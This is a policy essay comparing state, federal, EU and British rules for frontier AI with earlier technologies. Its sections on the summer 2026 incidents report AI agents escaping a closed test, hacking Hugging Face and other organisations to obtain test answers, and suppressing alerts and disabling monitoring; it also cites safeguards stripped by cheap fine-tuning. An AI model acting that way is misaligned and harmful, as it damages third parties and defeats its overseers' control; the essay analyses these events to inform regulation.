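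The rules are even weaker for smaller companies. A developer that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must still report critical incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, as does the duty to write a framework. Legislators used revenue as the threshold to spare start-ups from paperwork. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford to comply, but a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. Safe Superintelligence, which has nothing on sale, could therefore train a very dangerous model without any state requiring it to write a safety plan.

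### Incidents that nobody has to report

The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

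The phrase about human oversight leaves out an obvious danger. If a criminal uses a model to shut down hospitals across several states, directing it at each step, the attack does not fit the category for cyberattacks because a human is in charge. Nor has the model escaped control, because it obeyed its user. A developer could apparently leave this risk out of its framework.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. Theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. On this wording, a developer would not have to tell the state that a foreign spy had copied its best model if nobody was hurt. Loss of control also counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm to property counts if it reaches the catastrophic threshold. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such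 behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In July 2026, within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and exposed a gap in the law. SB 53 did not cover the attack, in which nobody was hurt, and Wiener considers that a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 1047 probably would have covered it, because developers would have had to report a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. They would also have had to report theft of weights on the same condition.

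In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### California against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of the break-in that same month. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he announced a lawsuit against the company and accused it of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

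The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also alleges that other agents broke into foreign government databases of health information and gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of those episodes, and the state apparently learned the number only by investigating.

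The complaint's caption cites two statutes, both of them adjacent rules. One is California's general law against unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a whole community, and lets officials ask a court to end the danger without having to find an injured customer. The state is seeking such an order as well as penalties. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 too if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

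The public knows little about how well the reporting system works. Companies and members of the public can file confidential reports through a portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must produce its first anonymised summary of reviewed incidents in 2027. The clearest public accusation that a company broke its framework is probably still the one the Midas Project made against OpenAI in February 2026, which OpenAI disputes. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

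### What an outside reviewer can add

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

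The audit covers compliance, so an auditor could report that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework was too weak to prevent anything. In a review published in October 2026, METR took on the harder question of whether the evidence supported a claim in an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had stated that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, was low.

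METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic showed METR but withheld from the public version also suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

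Someone who read only Anthropic's conclusion would learn that the risk was low, but not that the rating depends on a limit that each new generation of models pushes back, as METR's review adds. A "low" rating in July is therefore weak evidence of the risk from a model released a year later. The review also shows what redactions can hide, and all three state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

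No state requires a review of this kind. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but that approach could involve using them very little. METR depended on Anthropic's willingness to share unpublished evidence, and a company with more to hide would probably be less willing.

### The European Union and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many uses of AI and sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights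 or society as a whole that could spread widely, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

Under the European rules, developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. Under the code, a developer has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. This reporting rule would fit the Hugging Face attack better than California's definition does, but it is less clear how far the European duties cover an experimental model that a company has not put on the market.

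The biggest difference is what officials can do after they find a problem. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. It could use those powers even against a developer that had fully followed its own framework. European law does not require approval before release either, so the Commission would usually be acting on a model already in use.

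Britain has no dedicated frontier AI law. In 2023 the government asked existing regulators, such as those for competition, privacy and financial services, to apply a common set of principles under the powers they already had. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. AISI tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to require them to provide a model. Its public tests are some of the most informative available, but no British law requires a developer to act on the results.

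### The fight over state laws

American developers would rather follow one national law than fifty state laws, and the Trump administration wants to limit states' power to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. In the same order, he threatened some states' broadband funding and told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state rules on AI answers. The FTC issued a proposal on that question in July 2026.

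The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. Federal law normally displaces, or preempts, state law only through an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. All three states will also accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules, though Illinois will do so only if those rules also require comparable outside audits.

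In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would require large developers to publish frameworks, use the same thresholds for catastrophe as the states, and fine violators up to $1 million a day. A year-long violation could therefore lead to $365 million in fines, while California could fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation it proved.

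In return, states could not enforce their own laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but they could still regulate how people use AI. A document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

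Carson has a good argument about future rules. The Hugging Face break-in happened the month after the draft came out, and a state bound by preemption could not have responded by widening its definition of a reportable incident. But the draft's daily fine would give large developers a much stronger reason to comply than any existing state law does. In November Trahan proposed revisions that would let states keep stronger laws and would allow corrective orders. Those changes would address much of Carson's objection, but they would also remove the single national rule that the industry wanted in exchange.

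Senate majority leader John Thune and senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a stronger federal law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes a draft that would require developers to design their most capable models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power officials would hold.

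They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Without such tests, officials could do little with a power to block releases, because they would have to rely on the developer's own evidence that its model was dangerous.

### Objections and replies

Critics of frontier laws argue that nobody yet knows enough to write them, and the computation threshold is their best example. If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate Epoch estimates, a developer in two years could use about 1.25 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 today. That would exceed the European threshold but fall far below the American ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. An outdated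 threshold is a better reason to let a regulator adjust it than to have no law, since it would still cover the largest models.

Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, answered the broader worry about acting too soon by citing cars, electricity and air travel. He told the Daily Herald that in each case governments built safeguards rather than banning the technology or leaving it alone. That is true, but the safeguards often came late. Congress did not pass a national vehicle safety law until 1966, when road accidents were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. A similar delay with AI would be harder to defend if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

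Complying with several laws also costs money. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an emerging patchwork of state rules. For frontier models, the states' rules are still fairly similar. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can reuse most of one state's paperwork in the others and meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere. Compliance would cost more if thirty states each wrote their own audit rules, so the argument for a national law gets stronger as more states act.

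The $500 million revenue threshold puts nearly all the cost on large companies, which weakens some critics' suspicion that these companies support regulation to keep out smaller rivals. There is still good reason to question OpenAI's motives, because it asked for a stronger SB 53 a month after its own agents attacked another company, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. But large companies would benefit more from weak rules, which they could write into their own frameworks and then cite as proof of compliance. The industry's lobbying over SB 53 fits a preference for weak rules better than an attempt to keep out rivals. The Illinois audits carry a similar risk, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

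The free speech objection is the hardest to assess, because courts have not settled it for AI. The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak or to silence them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the law made them take positions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that a law requiring it to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk does the same. States can reply that courts usually allow laws that make companies disclose facts about their products, and that whether a model helped testers plan a cyberattack is much closer to a fact than how a company defines hate speech. A requirement to report confidentially to officials would probably be easier to defend in court than a requirement to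 publish.

A power to block releases would face a more serious challenge. A developer of open-weight models could argue, as Daniel Bernstein did about his encryption code, that the government may not require permission to publish. The government could answer that weights are more like a machine than a text, since people download them to run them and hardly anyone reads them to learn anything. It would also have a stronger case against a model that had helped testers design a pandemic virus than it had against an encryption program. Officials would need test results from before the release to make that case.

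## What the cases share and where they differ

To prevent a catastrophe, a rule has to work before the first one happens. Someone outside the company has to learn that a product is dangerous, the company has to meet a standard, and someone has to be able to stop the company or make it fix the problem. The rule also has to cover every company that could cause the disaster and survive a change of government. The table rates the rules for the earlier technologies and those that now apply to frontier models on these five requirements. The ratings are an editorial reading of the cases, not taken from any source, and several are open to dispute.

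| Case and main rule | Reveals danger before release | Sets a standard before harm | Lets someone stop or correct | Reaches every capable developer | Survives a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites: Section 5 and lawsuits | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Genetic tests sold to the public: device law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic tests ordered by doctors: laboratory law | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
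| Small drones: aviation law | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Made-to-order DNA: grant condition | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Nuclear power: federal licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI: purchasing conditions | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Frontier AI: liability | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Frontier AI: consumer law | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
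| Frontier AI: export controls | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Frontier AI: voluntary federal testing | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier AI: American state laws | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Frontier AI: EU AI Act | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The ratings describe powers that officials don't always use. Device law has a yes in every column, yet 23andMe sold its tests for more than five years before the FDA ordered it to stop. Export controls get "partly" for stopping a developer because officials used them in June 2026 to take two Anthropic models off the market, but could not have used them to stop a company from publishing its model weights.

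No American official has both authority over every frontier developer and the power to stop one. In the older cases, the power to stop a company belonged to the FDA, the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), all of which could withhold permission. Only the NRC got that power from a law about the technology itself. The FDA and the FAA used laws that Congress had passed before home genetic tests or camera drones existed. Adjacent rules can therefore include a power to stop something dangerous, but only if a legislature created that power earlier for another purpose.

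### How long each technology waited

Even when an existing rule fitted, someone had to apply it. The table shows the number of years from the first prominent warning, or the first clear case, to the first rule that had a real effect. Other starting dates would change some of the figures by a few years.

| Problem | Became known | Working rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering in laboratories | Scientists' letter, 1974 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | 2 |
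| Websites passing on visitors' details | FTC workshop, 1995 | GeoCities settlement, 1998 | 3 |
| Commercial drones | Pirker's flight, 2011 | Part 107, 2016 | 5 |
| Unreliable genetic tests sold to the public | GAO investigation, 2006 | FDA order to 23andMe, 2013 | 7 |
| Made-to-order DNA | Advisory board's proposal, 2006 | National policy in full effect, 2027, for federal grantees | 21 |
| Clinical validity of laboratories' own tests | FDA suggests regulating them, 1992 | None | 34 so far |

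The NIH and the FTC acted fastest because the powers they already had fitted the problem. The two longest waits involve gaps that no agency clearly had the power to fill. Nuclear power had no wait because Congress passed the first atomic energy law a year after the first bombs and rewrote it in 1954, three years before the first full-scale civilian plant opened.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 21 months after releasing it, a shorter time than any wait in the table. A rule can still be useful after one model is retired because it can cover the model's successors. The bigger problem is that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a rule that took two years to arrive could no longer prevent a dangerous ability from becoming widely available.

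### The break-ins of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, in a closed system meant to have no internet access. Its agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the answers to the test, apparently without human instruction. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

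About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, and when OpenAI came forward it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data, according to KQED. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its models. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

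Of the American rules already in force, California's SB 53 came closest to covering the test itself, because it requires reports on models that developers use internally. But OpenAI did the assessment itself, and the state had no power to reject the result. The other rules had little bearing on the test. Purchasing conditions protect the buyer, and export controls do not govern what a Californian company does with its own chips at home. The White House's testing framework was unfinished, and it covers models that a company is about to release.

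SB 53 also did not require OpenAI to report the attack, which injured nobody. Only one of the law's incident categories requires no actual harm. It covers models that deceive their developers, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack met its conditions. They object that a state often needs a report to find out whether an incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the state's emergency services office, said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. If it had, OpenAI would have had to provide little more than a date and a short summary.

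State attorneys general acted next, under consumer law. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August demanding transparency, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They argued that the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the hack, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI could legally ignore that demand because a letter is not a court order. Alabama issued a subpoena that month, and senators sent Altman questions in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

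Criminal law on hacking assumes a human hacker. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, pointed out that the law punishes people who knowingly break in, and OpenAI may never have intended to attack Hugging Face. A public interest law group still sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

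The group relies on California's computer crime law and on a second state law, in force since January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the second law bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even with that defense barred, the group probably has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, which will be hard if its staff learned of the attack afterwards.

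The strongest legal response was California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, almost four months after the company's announcement. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support that reply, but it is a better argument for a rule covering all developers than for leaving OpenAI alone.

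Bonta's complaint draws on what OpenAI chose to publish, including an October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI had published less, the state would have had less to use against it. The outside investigators, METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, also depended on OpenAI. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated, according to Mission Local.

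In the weeks after the attack, OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). No one else publicly halted any of the company's work in that period.

If the agents had shut down a hospital's network instead and patients had died, SB 53 would have required a report, and the families could have sued. But before the deaths, every official would have had the same powers as in the real case.

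### The case for general law

Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* makes the best recent argument for relying on general law. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" before it tried to restrict printing, and later generations panicked over comic books and video games. Dickinson argues that legislators cannot learn enough to regulate a technology that is still changing. The largest companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules, and agencies' procedures are so slow that agencies stop updating old rules.

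Dickinson's example of rules that favour large companies is a 2024 Mississippi law that required social media companies to check users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival to the big platforms, stopped operating in the state. He would rely on the law of injury, contract, fraud and crime, which judges adapt case by case, and he wants any new legislation to be "rare, modest, and general".

Several of the cases support him. In 1977 members of Congress wanted to write that year's fears about genetic engineering into law, but the feared escapes of engineered organisms never happened. In 2012 Congress protected model aircraft clubs with wording that stopped the FAA from registering drones three years later. Section 230 may be the best example, because Congress wrote it for the online forums of 1996, and for two decades it blocked many ordinary lawsuits against companies that grew to have billions of users.

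Dickinson's point about rules going out of date applies to old statutes too. The Department of Agriculture could not regulate a new grass because it contained nothing from a "plant pest", and the FDA lost its case over laboratories' tests because of the meaning of "device". Dickinson could answer that he is defending judge-made law, which has no fixed wording. But drones and genetic tests were regulated mostly by agencies applying statutes, not by judges developing case law. Slow procedures also do not explain why officials took thirteen years to revise their DNA-screening guidance, because it was voluntary and they could have rewritten it at any time.

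Regulatory capture is a problem with or without a statute. Industry lobbying weakened SB 53, which lets each developer write its own safety plan, and that is good evidence for Dickinson's argument. But leading developers also reviewed a draft of the White House's voluntary testing framework.

The harder problem for Dickinson is that judges adapt the law by deciding many cases, each brought by someone who has been harmed. That worked against companies that leaked card details, because thousands of small leaks gave the courts time to learn and left most companies able to pay. It cannot work if the first case is a disaster that destroys the defendant.

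### The case for a law about AI

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology, from research onwards, and not only its separate uses. They open with an experiment at MIT in which researchers asked a model made by Meta how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The model refused, but it gave detailed advice after about $200 of further training had removed its safeguards. Arbel and colleagues accept that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. They use the experiment to show how cheaply someone other than the developer removed the safeguards.

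Arbel and colleagues think AI differs from earlier technologies in several ways. Models learn abilities that nobody programmed, some of which surprise their developers, and nobody fully understands how the models work inside. A finished model costs little to copy, and models increasingly act without a person directing each step. Because some of the possible harms are irreversible, they favour precaution, with oversight before harm occurs, but would keep lawsuits as part of the system.

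The 2026 break-ins fit this argument well. The agents attacked another company while their developer was still testing them, so a rule about how customers use AI would have come too late. The history of genetic engineering is an example of flexible precaution working. The NIH's guidelines had the features that Arbel and colleagues want. They applied to the technology itself, at the research stage, before anyone was hurt, and the NIH relaxed them as evidence came in. But scientists in 1974 feared irreversible harm and turned out to be too pessimistic, so the history is also a warning against rigid precaution.

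The weak point of their argument is its long list of harms, which runs from discrimination and fraud to unemployment, military use and threats to democracy. Existing law already covers discrimination and fraud, and a lawyer can usually identify the victim and the loss. One statute covering them all would need a different standard for each harm, and Dickinson's worries about forecasting would apply to every standard. Their argument is strongest for harms that nobody could repair or compensate for.

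The MIT experiment is also a reason not to rely on any single country's law, because the developer of a downloadable model may be in a country without such a law.

### Which technologies Congress left alone

The internet, drones and genetic testing came through without a comprehensive statute and with tolerable damage, as people who favour adjacent rules often point out. This is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because legislatures tended to pass a dedicated law when a product killed many people at once. The technologies without their own statute are therefore mostly ones whose failures people could survive. A leaked password or a crashed drone hurts a limited number of people, and the company or the regulator can then correct the mistake. In 1937, by contrast, an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and it killed about 100 people. The next year Congress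 required drug makers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

Made-to-order DNA is the main exception, since it could contribute to a pandemic and has gone about 20 years with mostly voluntary screening and no known disaster. That record is reassuring only up to a point. If the chance of a disaster is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of 20 quiet years is

(1 − p)^20

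If the risk of a disaster is 3 per cent a year, the chance of going 20 years without one is 0.97^20, or about 54 per cent. Twenty quiet years are therefore not enough to tell whether the risk is that high or close to zero.

Because of this problem, we cannot tell from the record of drones and websites whether AI is as dangerous as its critics fear. Anyone who relies on that record has to argue separately that AI's failures will be small enough to learn from. The summer's break-ins were that small, and Congress has had a chance to learn from them, but nobody has shown that the next ones will be as small.

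Nuclear power is the other exception, because Congress acted before any civilian accident. It could do so because the bombs of 1945 had already shown the danger and the government owned the technology. Private companies own frontier models, and no comparable event has settled the argument about how dangerous they are.

### What a licence costs

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC can shut down a licensed reactor before anything goes wrong. In March 1979, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, it ordered five reactors to close because a computer program had miscalculated how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation in an accident at an American commercial reactor. The licensing system is part of the reason, though operators also wanted to avoid wrecking an expensive plant.

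Nuclear licensing also had drawbacks. No utility won approval to build a new power reactor between 1978 and 2012. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never sold power commercially, because state and county officials refused to help plan the evacuation that federal rules required. Licensing explains only part of the industry's decline, since growth in electricity demand also slowed, interest rates rose, and builders made expensive mistakes. The two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia that the NRC approved in 2012 opened about seven years late at more than twice the original estimate, and much of that overrun came from construction. Still, utilities burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more Americans than reactors have. A rule against rare accidents can cause more deaths than it prevents if it keeps people using a more dangerous alternative.

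A dedicated regulator can also grow too close to its industry. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

A reactor runs for decades, so a review of several years can make sense. An AI developer may replace a model within two years, so a review that long would amount to a ban. Licensing AI models would require a much faster procedure and examiners who could keep up with it.

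*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that the right governance model depends on the features of the technology. The nuclear model suits AI that could cause broad harm, takes great resources to build and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor. The internet model suits AI that poses little risk. AI that is easy to obtain but very dangerous is more like genetic engineering. Vermeer advises caution about copying the controls on encryption, and finds that physical assets are much easier to govern than ideas or software.

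This is a better guide than choosing one analogy for all AI, but a single model can move from one of his categories to another. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that officials can find, which resembles the nuclear case. If the developer then publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and the case becomes more like genetic engineering, where the useful controls are often on other steps, such as checking who orders DNA. Strict oversight therefore makes most sense during training and before release.

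Vermeer's history also complicates Dickinson's argument about bad forecasts. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. The forecast is at least as likely to have failed partly because governments acted on it, through inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as to have been wrong from the start.

### A narrow statute beside general law

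Dickinson allows for modest new laws, and Arbel and colleagues want to keep lawsuits, so their positions are closer than their titles suggest. Under a middle position, Congress would pass a short statute that provides information about frontier models before release and a power to stop a dangerous one, both of which general law lacks. Liability, consumer law and other existing rules would handle everything else. California's law against the "autonomous AI" defence is a small example of this approach, because it leaves ordinary injury law in place and settles one point that AI had made uncertain.

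Arnold and Llerena set out what the information half might contain. Developers would report a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. They would also report regularly on models they use only internally, which are often more capable than those on sale and may have fewer safeguards. A regulator could adjust the list of reportable events as knowledge improved and investigate reports that left too much out. To limit the burden, a company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena would also have states share what they learn with the federal government, though some state laws now restrict such sharing.

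A duty to report irregular activity within 15 days might have made a difference in 2026. OpenAI noticed such activity in May, so its report would have been due by mid-June at the latest, probably before the attack on Hugging Face. But officials would still have had to understand the report and act on it within weeks, and California's emergency services office has no power to halt a test.

Officials with the power to issue stop orders can block a dangerous model without a licensing system, in which every developer must wait for approval. Developers of safe models lose little time, but officials can act only if they learn of a danger early, so stop orders depend on the reporting duty. The European Commission already has a version of this power for models on the market, and the bill that senators were drafting in September 2026 would let the federal government block a release.

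The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best argument against giving officials the power to block releases. Judge Lin found that officials had used a law against sabotage to punish the company for criticising them, and they could use this power to punish a developer more severely. A statute could reduce the danger by requiring test results and written reasons, limiting orders to defined catastrophic risks, and giving the developer a quick hearing before a judge. These safeguards would not fully protect a developer, because judges often defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did over Claude.

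The general law would also have to remain in force if Congress passed a safety statute, because companies may ask for protection from lawsuits in return for accepting one. If Congress capped AI developers' liability, as it did for the nuclear industry, and required only reports in exchange, developers would lose one of their main financial reasons to be careful.
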